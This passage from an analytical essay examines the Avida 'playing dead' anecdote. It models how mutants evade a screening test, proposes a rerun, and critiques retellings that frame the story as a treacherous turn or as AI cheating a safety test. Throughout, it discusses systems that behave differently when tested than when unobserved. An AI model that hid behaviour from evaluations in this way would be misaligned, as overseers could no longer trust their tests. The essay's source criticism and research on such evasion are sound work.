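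Zimmer's 2005 article reports what Ofria told him, so it does not independently confirm the story. Zimmer does not describe seeing the organisms, their genomes or any data. If Ofria misunderstood his own experiment, both accounts contain the same error. Their agreement shows that he has told the story consistently, which is a reason to trust his memory but adds no support for his diagnosis.

The article quotes Ofria on the most general claim, that the organisms recognised a test and played dead in it. The role of the numbers appears only in Zimmer's paraphrase, but the 2018 account supports it. Three important details have no source earlier than 2018: that the organisms stopped replicating altogether, that random inputs only partly solved the problem, and that tracking replication rates along lineages finally solved it.

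The partial success of the random inputs matters because it is the closest thing in either account to an experimental test of Ofria's explanation. If the organisms were responding to fixed numbers, varying the numbers should have made it harder for them to escape the screen, and Ofria reports that it did. If the faster mutants had been getting through for some unrelated reason, such as unstable genomes, the change should have made little difference. Ofria gives no measurements from before or after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown, and the only evidence that it occurred is an account published at least 13 years later.

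## How mutants could pass the test and still replicate faster

Ofria's diagnosis requires only mutation and natural selection, because he limited replication in one environment while the organisms competed in another. The organisms did not have to sense danger or know that they were being tested.

Let T stand for an organism's replication rate in the test environment and P for its rate in the population. Ofria's screening rule was:

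remove the mutant if T(mutant) > T(parent)

He wanted to stop P from rising. The rule does this if an organism runs the same way in both environments, because T and P are then equal. If the organism runs differently in the two, the rule holds down T while selection still favours a higher P.

The rule removes only mutants that replicate faster than their parents in the test. A mutant therefore passes if it skips its tasks on the test inputs or fails to replicate at all.

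Ofria could also have removed any mutant with a T of zero. This would have removed the organisms that halted, and it need not have undermined his study of robustness, because a parent gains nothing from an offspring that cannot replicate, whether the software removes it at birth or a neighbour's offspring overwrites it later. But mutants that only skipped a task would have passed this check because they still copied themselves in the test. Some would have passed even if he had kept only mutants with exactly the parent's rate, since a mutant that skips its new task may use exactly as many cycles as its parent.

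### A route in two mutations

The simplest route to playing dead starts with a mutation whose only effect is to stop an organism from replicating when it reads the test inputs. A later mutation speeds up replication in the population. The table follows this route using the imaginary organism from earlier, which replicates at 0.26 and would reach 0.48 by gaining the task NOT.

| Mutant | Parent's T | Mutant's T | Mutant's P | Result |
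|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains NOT without halting in the test | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.48 | Removed |
| Halts on the test inputs | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 | Kept, with no advantage |
| Gains NOT after its parent already halts | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | Kept, and spreads |
| Later stops halting on the test inputs | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | Removed |

If a mutant replicates faster before its lineage has evolved to halt in the test, the rule eliminates it at birth. Once the lineage halts in the test, the rule no longer detects any increase in its replication rate.

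An organism needs no special instruction to stop replicating. Ofria and Wilke list several conditions under which Avida ignores an attempt to divide. One is that the organism has copied code into less than half of its offspring's memory. A comparison that ends the copy loop early when the registers hold certain values could therefore leave a program running without dividing until the test's time limit runs out. The test would then count it as dead, even if it copies itself normally on other inputs.

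Such a mutation is harmless only if the inputs in the population rarely trigger it. A program that halts on one particular 32-bit number would halt on about one random input in 4.3 billion. A program that halts whenever a comparison comes out a certain way might halt on half of all random inputs, and it would then lose at least half of its replication. The comparison also takes processing time. Adding one cycle to the ancestor's 189 slows replication by about 0.5%, which is under Covert's 1% threshold for a nearly neutral mutation but far above the 0.03% limit that *Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution* gives for a population of 3,600. There could be no slowdown if the mutation changed an instruction that the program was already executing to no effect.

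A neutral mutation of this kind can spread by chance. When a population is full, each offspring replaces a random individual, which *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* identifies as a source of genetic drift in Avida. In a population of 3,600, a single such mutant has a 1 in 3,600 chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole population. If one birth in 100,000 produced a new halting mutant, one would take about 100,000 generations on average to take over by drift, more than twice the length of Covert's runs.

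But halting mutants don't have to take over before one of them speeds up. Covert discusses a mathematical analysis by Iwasa and colleagues, who called this stochastic tunnelling: in a large enough population, a small group with a neutral or even harmful mutation can produce a fitter descendant before the group dies out. For a neutral first mutation in a well-mixed population, the chance per generation that a successful line of this kind arises is roughly

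*N* × *h* × √(*k* × *f*)

where *N* is the population size, *h* the share of births that produce a new halting mutant, *k* the share of halting organisms' offspring that gain a faster replication rate, and *f* the chance that such an offspring founds a lasting line. Take *N* = 3,600, *h* = 1 in 100,000, *k* = 1 in 1,000 and *f* = one half. The wait falls to about 1,200 generations. All the rates here are invented, and nobody knows how often mutations made Ofria's organisms halt on his inputs. The calculation does show that even a rare and useless first mutation need not hold up evolution for long.

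This would explain why replication rates stayed constant at first in Ofria's experiment. While no organism halted in the test, the rule removed every faster mutant. Rates could rise only after a lineage that halted in the test had appeared, survived by luck and produced a faster mutant. The delay is weak evidence for this route, because any loophole that required a rare mutation would also cause a delay.

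Halting and skipping tasks both get an organism past the rule, but one halting mutation hides every later gain in replication rate, while an organism that skips tasks has to hide each gain separately. Suppose an organism skips NOT in the test but keeps copying itself, and a mutation then adds a second copy instruction to its copy loop. The test would detect the faster copying, and the rule would remove the mutant. If the organism halted instead, T would remain zero whether the improvement was in its tasks or its copy loop. This is a reason to prefer the 2018 account, in which the organisms stopped replicating, to a literal reading of Zimmer's, in which they stopped processing numbers.

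The last row of the table shows that the rule would also have preserved the behaviour once it existed. A halting parent has a T of zero, so the rule removes any mutant offspring that replicates in the test at all, even one no faster than its parent in the population. Mutations that break the response to the test inputs are therefore effectively lethal. This assumes that Ofria measured parents in the test environment too. If he instead compared a mutant's test result with its parent's rate in the population, offspring that lost the response could survive as long as they were no faster than their parents. Their descendants would need the response again only to replicate faster.

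### Chance after the inputs became random

After Ofria drew the test inputs from the same distribution as those in the population, organisms no longer benefited from responding to particular numbers. Lehman and colleagues report that organisms then performed tasks only some of the time. This randomness most likely came from the inputs, because a program may perform a task only when its inputs meet some condition.

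Ofria and Wilke also mention that experimenters can have Avida fill newly allocated memory with random code instead of a default instruction. A program that executed some of that code could behave differently from one run to the next. Lehman and colleagues don't say which setting Ofria used.

Every copy of a genome got the same test result when the inputs were fixed, but with random inputs one copy could fail while an identical one passed. A mutant that performed a valuable task 90% of the time still had a 10% chance of passing, and similar mutants would arise many times in a large population.

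Getting through once is not enough, because the mutant's own mutated offspring face the test as well. A simple model shows when performing a task occasionally is worth the losses. It is an illustration and does not come from either account of the experiment. Suppose that:

- a task multiplies the replication rate by *b*;
- an organism performs it with probability *p*;
- a share *u* of offspring carry a new mutation, and only these go through the test;
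- Ofria compares each of them with the score its parent got when it passed, without performing the task.

Assume also that the new mutations have no other effect and that the task takes no extra time. The organism's average replication rate, relative to one that never performs the task, is 1 + *p*(*b* − 1). A share *up* of its offspring are tested, perform the task during the test and are removed. Its relative growth is therefore

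(1 − *up*) × (1 + *p*(*b* − 1))

A result above 1 means that the organism's line spreads. If every offspring is a mutant (*u* = 1) and the task doubles the replication rate (*b* = 2), the formula reduces to 1 − *p*². This is below 1 whenever *p* is above 0, so performing the task occasionally never helps the line spread. An organism that performed the task half the time, as in Lehman and colleagues' example, would have a relative growth of only 0.75. If the task instead quadruples the rate (*b* = 4), growth peaks at 1.33 when *p* is one third. If the task doubles the rate but only a fifth of offspring are mutants, an organism that performs it half the time has a relative growth of 1.35.

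Some value of *p* is advantageous whenever *b* is greater than 1 + *u*. Every task in Avida's default environment at least doubles merit, so all of them meet this condition if the extra processing time is negligible and at least some offspring are not mutants. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the mutation rate. *Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution* gives the probability that an offspring has no mutation as (1 − *R*) raised to the power of the genome's length, where *R* is the error rate per copied instruction. This gives *u* for the paper's populations whose genomes were fixed at 100 instructions. The table includes these values and those from two other Avida experiments, and assumes that *p* is one half.

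| Settings taken from | Mutated offspring (*u*) | Growth with *b* = 2 | Growth with *b* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenski and colleagues | about 20% | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Covert | 25% | 1.31 | 2.19 |
| *Selective pressures*, *R* = 0.5% | 39.4% | 1.20 | 2.01 |
| *Selective pressures*, *R* = 1.0% | 63.4% | 1.02 | 1.71 |
| *Selective pressures*, *R* = 1.5% | 77.9% | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| Every offspring mutated | 100% | 0.75 | 1.25 |

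Ofria was studying high mutation rates, so his settings may have been closer to the bottom of the table. If so, organisms would have gained little from occasionally performing tasks that only double merit, and much of the rise he saw after randomising the inputs probably came from more valuable tasks. EQU, for example, multiplies merit by 32 and gives a relative growth of 8.25 even in the bottom row.

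Under the formula, relative growth can also be highest when *p* is 1. With *u* = 0.2 and *b* = 2, for example, an organism that always performed the task would have a relative growth of 1.6, since most of its offspring would never be tested. But the first such organism would be a mutant and would be certain to perform the task in the test, so the test would eliminate it. The test therefore keeps *p* below 1, even where a higher *p* would be better for a line already in the population.

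### How the timing of rewards changes the result

The model applies the reward immediately, which inflates its estimate of the organism's average speed. In Avida, the tasks an organism completes in one cycle set its merit, and its offspring's, for the next. If the organism reads new random numbers in every cycle, some cycles will be fast and others slow. The slow ones last longer, so the fraction of time it spends at the higher speed is less than *p*.

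With this delay included, relative growth *g* is the solution to

(2 − *up*) × [*p* × 2^(−*g*/*b*) + (1 − *p*) × 2^(−*g*)] = 1

The first factor counts the parent and its surviving offspring after a division, and the terms in brackets account for fast and slow cycles. An organism that never performs the task still has a *g* of 1. For *u* = 1, *b* = 4 and *p* = one third, growth drops from 1.33 to about 1.05. For *u* = 0.2, *b* = 2 and *p* = one half, it drops only from 1.35 to about 1.28. Performing the task occasionally would still have been an advantage at ordinary mutation rates, but if nearly every offspring was a mutant, it would have helped only for tasks with large rewards.

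### What the mutant was compared with

The results also depend on how Ofria obtained the parent's rate, which Lehman and colleagues do not specify. He may have kept the parent's old score, as in the model, or run the parent and mutant side by side on the same new inputs.

If he ran each mutant and its parent on the same inputs, the test would remove almost none of a line of occasional performers. A mutant that inherits its parent's condition for performing the task will perform it on exactly the same inputs, so their rates will be equal and the mutant will survive. Only the first organism in the line, whose parent never performed the task, has a risk *p* of being removed. After that, the factor (1 − *up*) disappears and relative growth is 1 + *p*(*b* − 1), before allowing for the delay in rewards. With *u* = 1, *b* = 2 and *p* = one half, this is 1.5 instead of 0.75. At these values of *u*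 and *b*, the strategy increases growth for any *p* above zero, which it could never do under the original assumption.

Testing parent and offspring on the same inputs would also let organisms increase *p* gradually. Suppose a parent performs the task on 50% of inputs and its offspring performs it on those and another 10%. The offspring outperforms its parent only on the extra 10%, so it has a 90% chance of passing. If it were compared with an old score from a run without the task, it would have only a 40% chance. A line that went from never performing the task to always performing it in ten equal steps would face a 10% risk of removal at each step, although the rule would remove any mutant that made the change all at once.

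Ofria might also have tested the parent again on different random inputs, or used its latest rate in the population. The mutant would then be removed only if it performed the task and its parent did not, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*). In the same example, relative growth would be 1.125. So two of the three ways of comparing mutants with their parents give occasional performance a larger advantage than the basic model does, and Ofria's report that replication rates kept rising is easier to explain if he used one of those two.

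Testing each mutant several times would have reduced the problem but not solved it. If Ofria had run ten tests on different inputs and removed any mutant that beat its parent's old score even once, an organism that performed a task half the time would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. But an organism that performed EQU only 5% of the time would have had about a 60% chance. By the reasoning behind the basic formula, its relative growth would be about 1.5 even if every offspring was a mutant. Running ten tests per mutant would also have multiplied the computation needed for the screen.

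### Why tracking the lineage worked

Ofria finally fixed the problem by eliminating any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. If he measured the rates in the population, this removed the difference between T and P that every earlier escape had depended on. An organism would have to actually replicate slowly in the population to pass, so it would have no advantage to pass on to its offspring.

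Tracking also covers organisms that the original screen ignored. Ofria paused Avida only when a mutation occurred, so the unmutated offspring of an organism that performed only occasionally entered the population untested. A limit on every organism in the lineage makes *u* irrelevant.

The delay in rewards would have made such a limit particularly effective against organisms that sped up by performing tasks. When an organism divides, Avida can calculate its new merit from the tasks it has just completed, and already has a count of the cycles the organism used. The software could therefore remove the organism and its offspring before either runs at the higher speed. Lehman and colleagues don't describe this procedure, but it fits their wording that these organisms "would have otherwise" out-replicated their ancestors. An ordinary organism becomes two when it divides. One that performed a forbidden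 task before half of its divisions would leave none after those and two after the rest, for an average of one. A more valuable task would not help it, because it would never collect the reward.

A mutant with a more efficient copy loop is harder to remove before it reproduces. The loop speeds up the mutant's first cycle, before the software has measured the mutant in the population, so the mutant can produce an offspring early and overwrite a neighbour. The software can still remove the mutant and its offspring once it measures the shorter gestation time at division. Mutants that die before dividing are never measured, but they leave no descendants.

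The method has other drawbacks. Each organism has to carry a record of its ancestors' replication rates, and Ofria had to decide which of those rates to use as the limit. If an organism's speed varied with its inputs, as its ancestors' had, it might exceed a limit based on an ancestor's slower cycle, and the software would then remove it even though it had not improved. Setting the limit at the fastest rate of any ancestor would make this less likely. But tracking needs no separate test run for each mutant, so it may have been faster than the original screen.

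Comparing organisms with all their ancestors instead of only their parents also allows mutations that make up for earlier damage. Such a repair makes an organism faster than its parent, so Ofria's original rule would have removed the organism even if it was no faster than its grandparent. These repairs may be common in nature. Covert describes an experiment on the bacterium *E. coli* in which most lines made up for the effects of a harmful mutation within 200 generations. Under the original rule, an organism that ran the same way in both environments could pass on damage but never a repair, which would have penalised fragile genomes more than a high mutation rate does by itself. If the limit had been the fastest ancestral rate, a damaged line could have recovered its old speed but gone no faster, and the experiment would have come closer to measuring the benefit of robustness alone.

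## Published experiments on the same abilities, and what a rerun would need

To play dead, Ofria's organisms had to react to something in their surroundings by halting, or at least by skipping their tasks. Later Avida experiments produced organisms that did each of these things. The researchers were studying how organisms adapt to a changing environment, so they had no reason to remove fast replicators. Their results make the individual parts of Ofria's story more credible, but none of the experiments reproduced the whole story.

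### Switching tasks on and off

Phenotypic plasticity is the ability of one genome to produce different behaviour in different environments. Researchers found two forms in early Avida work, according to an overview by ISAL, the International Society for Artificial Life. An organism with static plasticity runs the same code everywhere but gets different results, while one with dynamic plasticity senses its environment and runs different code. Either form could let an organism skip a task, but it would normally need the dynamic form to halt in one environment and copy itself in another.

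*The Evolutionary Origins of Phenotypic Plasticity* (Lalejini and Ofria, 2016) describes how plasticity evolved in populations of 3,600 organisms over 100,000 updates. Each population alternated between two environments, one that rewarded NAND and punished NOT and one that did the reverse. Lalejini and Ofria added an instruction that returned 1 if the organism would be rewarded for outputting its current number, −1 if it would be punished and 0 if neither. They based the design on an earlier experiment by Clune and colleagues, in which an organism got feedback only after performing a task and risking the punishment.

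Each treatment had 50 populations. At the end, the researchers ran the most common genome from each population in both environments.

| Treatment | Genome changed its tasks with the environment | Genome performed only the rewarded task in each |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (environment switches every 100 updates) | 31 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Lower mutation rate | 38 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Higher mutation rate | 25 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
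| Switch every 50 updates | 36 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Switch every 200 updates | 16 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Control (constant environment, both tasks rewarded) | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Conditional behaviour often evolved when it was useful. It was absent from the control, where the most common genomes always performed both tasks. Ofria's screening rule also made conditional behaviour useful.

Two of the findings suggest that it was harder for Ofria's organisms to evolve plasticity. He was studying high mutation rates, and plasticity was less common at higher rates, though the trend was only borderline significant (p = 0.058). The more important finding is that organisms usually performed a task unconditionally before they performed it conditionally. This was true of NAND in the ancestors of all 31 plastic populations in the baseline treatment, and of NOT in 28 of the 31. Ofria's rule blocked this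 route for any new task, so the response to the test had to evolve before the task or together with it.

According to ISAL, researchers later killed organisms that evolved such intermediate stages and found that the stages were important for plasticity. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to Ofria's, because it also removed organisms for their behaviour. Killing the organisms that showed the forbidden behaviour would have made little difference if they had readily evolved to hide it, so organisms in Avida evidently don't escape every screen.

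### Input numbers as the cue

Lalejini and Ofria's organisms had an instruction designed to sense their environment. The organisms in the story had only the input numbers as a cue. Fortuna (2022) studied this kind of cue directly in *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism*. Each environment in the study is a specific sequence of 32-bit input numbers, and a genome is plastic if it performs different tasks on different sequences.

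Fortuna sampled 512,000 genomes of 100 instructions each, with 1,000 genomes for every possible combination of the nine standard tasks. The inputs can change an organism's behaviour by changing which instructions it executes. They can also change its behaviour when it executes the same instructions, because its output may match a task for some numbers and not for others.

One genome performed OR on one set of inputs and OR_N on another. It executed more than twice as many instructions per offspring on the second set. Under Avida's standard rewards, OR earns twice the merit of OR_N, so this organism would replicate more than four times as fast on the first set as on the second. If Ofria had used the second set in his test, he would have badly underestimated the organism's replication rate.

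Fortuna adds that the inputs might make a normally viable organism unable to produce offspring that can replicate. This is the best published support for the 2018 account, because the cue and the effect match the story and the organism needs no special sensing instruction. But Fortuna sampled these genomes instead of evolving them against a test. The study shows that ordinary Avida programs can respond to their inputs in this way, but not how often selection would favour a program that did.

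### Pausing until conditions change

*Evolution of an Adaptive Sleep Response in Digital Organisms* (Beckmann, McKinley and Ofria, 2007) describes an experiment in which organisms evolved to stop working for part of the day. Organisms earned energy from tasks only while a resource was available. At first it was available all day, but every 500 days the researchers shortened its daily availability by one sixteenth of a day, until it was never available. Organisms had instructions for sensing the resource, reading the time and sleeping. A sleep instruction lasted 10 to 80 times as long as an ordinary one and used a hundredth of the energy.

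In 37 of 50 populations, organisms evolved to sleep when the resource was absent. In one population, 2,111 of the 3,600 organisms were asleep at the same time. The researchers print part of an evolved program, a five-instruction loop that puts the organism to sleep, checks for the resource and repeats if there is none. In an isolated test without the resource, an organism that entered this loop before dividing would never leave it and would count as dead.

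Sleeping put an organism at a disadvantage, because others kept replicating in the meantime. To measure this disadvantage, Beckmann and colleagues replaced the sleep instructions with one that did nothing for a single cycle. This inert instruction became significantly more common in the genomes than the sleep instructions had been, so selection was working against sleep even as the daily pattern evolved.

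Unlike sleep, halting in Ofria's test did not make an organism fall behind its competitors, because he paused the whole population while he tested a mutant. In that respect, playing dead should have been easier to evolve than sleep. But Beckmann and colleagues gave their organisms ready-made instructions for sensing and sleeping, while neither account of Ofria's experiment mentions any special instructions.

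### The design of a rerun

ISAL lists dozens of Avida papers, and none appears from its title to repeat Ofria's experiment. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the list could easily miss a student project, an unpublished attempt or a recent paper. Avida is open source, so someone who can modify the code to apply the screening rule could manage a rerun.

The basic design needs four groups of populations, with the screen on or off and the test inputs fixed or random. When the screen is off, the software should still test every mutant but remove none. A fifth group should use Ofria's final repair, which limited each organism to the replication rate of its ancestors. The 2018 account predicts these results:

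| Screen | Test inputs | Replication rates in the population |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Fixed | Rise from the start |
| Off | Random | Rise from the start |
| On | Fixed | Stay level, then rise |
| On | Random | Rise, but less than with fixed inputs |
| Limit based on ancestors | No isolated test | Stay level |

The two groups without a screen should evolve alike, because the test has no effect on them. A consistent difference between them would point to a programming error.

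A rerun with populations of 3,600 organisms, the nine standard tasks and 100,000 updates would give results comparable with earlier work. Ofria's mutation rate is unknown, so the rerun should include at least a low and a high one. It should also start some populations from a simple ancestor and others from organisms that already perform tasks, because the preprint and journal versions of the story suggest different starting points. If the inputs are random, researchers would have to decide how to score the parent, and should try more than one method.

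The number of populations determines how rare a behaviour the rerun could detect. If playing dead evolves in a fraction *q* of populations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* populations is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With 50 populations, the chance of detecting the behaviour is about 92% if it evolves in 5% of populations, but only about 40% if it evolves in 1%. A hundred populations per group would give a 95% chance of detecting a behaviour that evolves in 3% of them.

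Each population in the group with fixed inputs should have its own set of test numbers. At the end, researchers can run the most common genome from each population on every population's numbers. A genome that halts on its own population's numbers but replicates on nearly all the others has evolved a specific response. One that halts on half of the sets is reacting to a more general property, such as which of two numbers is larger. Changing the test numbers one bit at a time would then show which bits trigger the response.

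Researchers should also run each final genome on about 1,000 random input sets drawn from the same distribution as the population's. For each run, they should record whether the organism divides, how many cycles it uses and which tasks it performs. They also need to count births in the population, because relying only on isolated tests would repeat the weakness the rerun was meant to investigate.

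### Removing the cue

If organisms escape the screen by reading the test numbers, they should no longer escape it when they cannot read them. *Adaptive Phenotypic Plasticity Stabilizes Evolution in Fluctuating Environments* (2021) included a similar control, with 100 populations per treatment. In one treatment, the researchers disabled the sensing instructions but kept the same changes in the environment. Those populations had to readapt through new mutations and accumulated many more genetic changes than the plastic populations.

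The control is less straightforward in Ofria's experiment because a single instruction both writes an output and reads a new input. Organisms without it cannot perform tasks, so their replication rates might stay level only because they lost the main way to speed up. Researchers could add two groups in which tasks earn no reward, and remove the instruction from only one of them. Organisms in both groups could still evolve to copy themselves more efficiently. If only the group that can read inputs evolves faster replication despite the screen, the inputs are the likely cue.

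A rerun could also keep the instruction and the rewards but supply the same fixed numbers in the test and in the population. Organisms could then perform tasks but could not use the numbers to tell the two settings apart. If replication rates still rose, either the organisms must be using some other difference between the settings, or the screen must be missing some changes altogether, such as those in genomes that copy themselves inaccurately.

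### How to read the results

The group with the screen on and fixed inputs would do most to separate the two accounts.

| Final genomes on the test numbers | Final genomes in the population | Account supported |
|---|---|---|
| Copy themselves but skip tasks | Perform tasks and replicate faster than the original ancestor | 2005, read literally |
| Stop copying themselves | Replicate faster than the original ancestor | 2018, and 2005 if "stopped processing numbers" meant a complete shutdown |
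| Skip tasks in some populations and halt in others | Replicate faster than the original ancestor | Both |
| Behave as they do in the population | Replicate faster than the original ancestor | Neither, because the screen failed for another reason |
| Any behaviour | Replicate no faster than the original ancestor | Neither, because the screen worked |

The second row would confirm only the first part of the 2018 account. The account also predicts that, with random inputs, genomes will evolve to perform a task on only some of the 1,000 input sets, and that the limit based on ancestors will stop the rise. If organisms halted on fixed numbers but random inputs stopped the rise completely, the account would be right about playing dead but wrong that a second repair was needed, at least under the rerun's settings.

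A rerun in which no population played dead would be harder to interpret than one in which some did. With 100 populations, it would suggest that the behaviour evolves in fewer than about 3% of populations under the chosen settings. Ofria may have used different settings, and may have seen the behaviour in only one population. Researchers would need to repeat the negative result across several mutation rates and starting organisms before it counted heavily against his account. A positive result would be informative even if the settings differed from Ofria's, because it would show that a screen with fixed inputs can produce the behaviour he described.

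## How later writers have cited the story

Readers began to retell the story within weeks of Zimmer's article, and by 2024 it had appeared in a survey of AI deception and in news coverage of that survey. The first retellings relied on Zimmer, while all the later ones discussed here draw on the 2018 collection, directly or through someone else's summary. Most of them correctly report that programs behaved differently in a test and replicated faster outside it, but they are much less reliable on what Ofria was trying to do.

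### Readers of the 2005 article

mrivorey's Slashdot post has only half a sentence on the scientists' attempts at "killing" the organisms, and it leaves out the rule that Ofria killed only mutants that had improved. Anyone who read the post and skipped the article would think he had been trying to wipe the organisms out.

Many of the replies were about sex, creationism and computer viruses. One commenter proposed using "playing dead" as an excuse the next time somebody phoned at 3 a.m. to report that a program had died. Another, under the heading "AI getting out of control", worried about military robots.

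An unsigned blog summary, posted under the article's title, *Testing Darwin*, was more accurate. It includes Ofria's name, his plan to halt adaptation, his rule of killing organisms with beneficial mutations, and Zimmer's detail that the organisms played dead by not processing numbers. It makes a small error in describing Ofria as testing the organisms "for mutations", since he tested organisms that had already mutated to find out what the mutation did. It also omits that the test's numbers served as a cue, so readers can't tell how a short program could react to being tested.

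Both summaries describe the story as a curiosity about evolution, without connecting it to the testing of AI systems. Most later writers cite it because of that connection.

### The list of specification gaming examples

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, began a master list of AI systems that had met their stated objectives in ways their designers did not want. Krakovna explained in *Specification gaming examples in AI* that such examples were scattered across several older lists, and that the new one was for clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. Krakovna explicitly included evolutionary algorithms that exploit their fitness functions. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and gave examples such as a student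 who gets a good mark by copying another student's homework.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list from April 2024, credits the collection by Lehman and colleagues for at least 12 entries, including Sims's falling creatures and the neural networks that alternated between eating and not eating. In a Boing Boing discussion, *There's something eerie about bots that teach themselves to cheat*, one reader linked to the collection as the original source for most of the examples and found it annoying that the media had picked up the list instead.

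The 2024 copy of Krakovna's list includes Ofria's story under the title "Playing dumb", but the entry's wording comes from a blog post written three years after Krakovna started the list.

### Muehlhauser's "treacherous turn"

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, came across the story in April 2021 and posted it the same day. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser 2021) presented it as a real case of a danger the philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned about in 2014. Bostrom imagined developers who keep a superintelligent AI in a controlled environment and release it only if it behaves well there. An unfriendly AI would have a reason to behave well until its release, so good behaviour there would be poor evidence of safety. Bostrom called the later change in behaviour a treacherous turn. Some people had told Muehlhauser that this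 was unrealistic, and he replied that it had already happened at least once, twenty years earlier.

Muehlhauser credits the researcher Carl Shulman with noticing the story as item 26 in a Chinese social media post and then finding that it had appeared in the 2018 collection. So the story was circulating in Chinese by 2021.

Muehlhauser handles the source most carefully of the later writers. He attributes the events to Ofria's own account and reprints the whole anecdote below his summary, so readers can check the summary against it. He also defines a treacherous turn precisely. In his definition, which is narrower than specification gaming, a system learns to detect when someone is testing it, hides an undesired property during the test, and shows it again afterwards.

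A weakness of his summary is that it says Ofria "wanted to limit the replication rate of a digital organism" but not why. A reader who knows only the summary would think the limit was the goal, when it was a means of studying robustness to mutation.

The other problem is in a footnote, where Muehlhauser writes that, according to Ofria, the events were part of the research that Wilke, Ofria and others eventually published in 2001. The anecdote is easy to read that way, but it cites the 2001 paper only for the research topic, and the paper reports a different experiment. Muehlhauser's "twenty years ago" seems to depend on this footnote, though the date is probably close, since Zimmer had the story by February 2005.

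### From the blog post to the list

The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* repeats Muehlhauser's summary almost word for word and credits him alongside the collection. The entry's current text can't be older than his post, though an earlier version of the list may have mentioned the experiment.

The list's copy of the entry changes "Computer scientist Charles Ofria" to "a researcher", so it no longer names the one person who could vouch for the story. It also leaves out the full quotation. Muehlhauser's own summary stops at the point where organisms get through the randomised test by chance and keep speeding up, but the quotation below it on his page goes on to describe Ofria's successful fix. Without that quotation, the experiment appears to end in failure.

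The "Playing dumb" entry also turned Muehlhauser's footnote into a formal reference. The list has one column for an example's original source and another for where the contributor found it, and this entry gives the 2001 paper as the original source, with a link to *Nature*. A reader who follows the link will find a peer-reviewed experiment on digital organisms at high mutation rates, with Ofria among its authors, and could easily conclude that the paper includes the playing-dead experiment.

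The list could correctly have cited the 2018 collection as the original source for Ofria's story, as it does in its entry on the carbon atoms that evolution placed at a single point in space. Adding the *Nature* paper was presumably an attempt to be more thorough, but it made a first-hand anecdote look like a published result.

### The survey by Park and colleagues

The most widely circulated retelling is probably the one in *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey by five researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Australian Catholic University and the Center for AI Safety. It argues that a range of AI systems have already learned to deceive. Its examples include CICERO, a Meta program that broke promises to other players in the board game *Diplomacy*, and Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed professionals into folding. The survey came out as a preprint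 in August 2023 and in the journal *Patterns* in 2024.

Ofria's experiment appears four times in the preprint. It is a one-line example in the executive summary and at the start of the section on AI systems built for a specific use, the subject of a short subsection called "Cheating the safety test", and part of a later discussion of how people might lose control of AI systems.

The subsection's name comes from the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleanly during emissions tests, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of pollutants. Park and colleagues call this "cheating the safety test" and apply the phrase to Ofria's organisms. A commenter called Kenny had made the same comparison under Muehlhauser's post in May 2021, adding that Volkswagen showed people would build such behaviour into machines on purpose. Unlike Volkswagen's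 code for recognising the test, the organisms' response evolved without anyone writing it.

The table compares the preprint's wording with the account in the 2018 collection.

| Wording in the preprint | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "One study of simulated evolution" | Loose | The source is an anecdote in a collection, with no paper of its own |
| Lehman and colleagues "trained AI agents" | Wrong | Ofria ran the experiment, and the organisms evolved without training |
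| "AI agents" | Loose | The collection calls them digital organisms |
| A "safety test" | Wrong | The screen was an experimental control and protected nobody |
| Designed to eliminate "faster-replicating variants" | Faithful | Ofria removed mutants that replicated faster than their parents in the test |
| Variants that "reproduced too quickly" | Loose | The limit was the parent's rate, not a fixed speed |
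| "Instead of actually eliminating fast-replicating variants" | Wrong | The screen did eliminate them, and replication rates held steady at first |
| "Learning to reproduce slowly as the experimenter intended" | Wrong | Ofria wanted replication rates to stop rising, not to fall |
| "Learned to play dead" | Faithful | The collection uses both "learning" and "playing dead" |
| Quick "when they were not under observation" | Loose | Ofria was also watching the population, where he saw the rates rise |
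| "Slowly when they were being evaluated" | Wrong | Organisms that recognised the test inputs stopped replicating |

Two of the loose phrases, "AI agents" and "one study", are easy to defend. A survey of dozens of systems needs a general term, and "AI agents" is a reasonable one for programs that read inputs, compute and act. In ordinary speech, most readers would accept "one study" for any experiment a scientist has carried out, but in a survey of empirical research it suggests a method and data that somebody could look up.

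Some of the people in the collection would dispute the phrase "simulated evolution". Lehman and colleagues maintain that systems such as Avida can be real instances of evolution, because replication, variation and selection occur in them. This distinction matters little for a survey of AI deception.

### What Ofria intended

The phrase about the experimenter's intention is the most misleading. Ofria did not set the organisms a goal of learning to replicate slowly. He would have been happy with a population that stayed at its starting speed. He tolerated slower mutants, but ordinary competition would have removed most of them. If he had wanted slow replication, a slow population would have been a success, and their undetected speed-up would have defeated his purpose.

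Lehman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of digital evolution. In engineering, researchers usually write a fitness function, a score for the outcome they want, and breed from the candidates that score highest. In the other kind, which includes Avida, organisms compete for processing time and space, and there is no target outcome. Saying that a system failed to learn what the experimenter intended makes sense for the first kind, but not for Avida. Ofria's organisms received rewards for performing tasks, which made them faster, and no reward for being slow. His screen only removed some of the mutants that competition would have favoured.

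The distinction also makes the story an odd fit for its place in the survey. Park and colleagues introduce their specific-use examples as mainly reinforcement-learning systems that developers trained to win competitive games. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour in response to rewards. A digital organism isn't trained this way, and its genome does not improve during its life. Where the preprint describes organisms as learning to play dead, this can only mean that the mix of genomes in the population changed.

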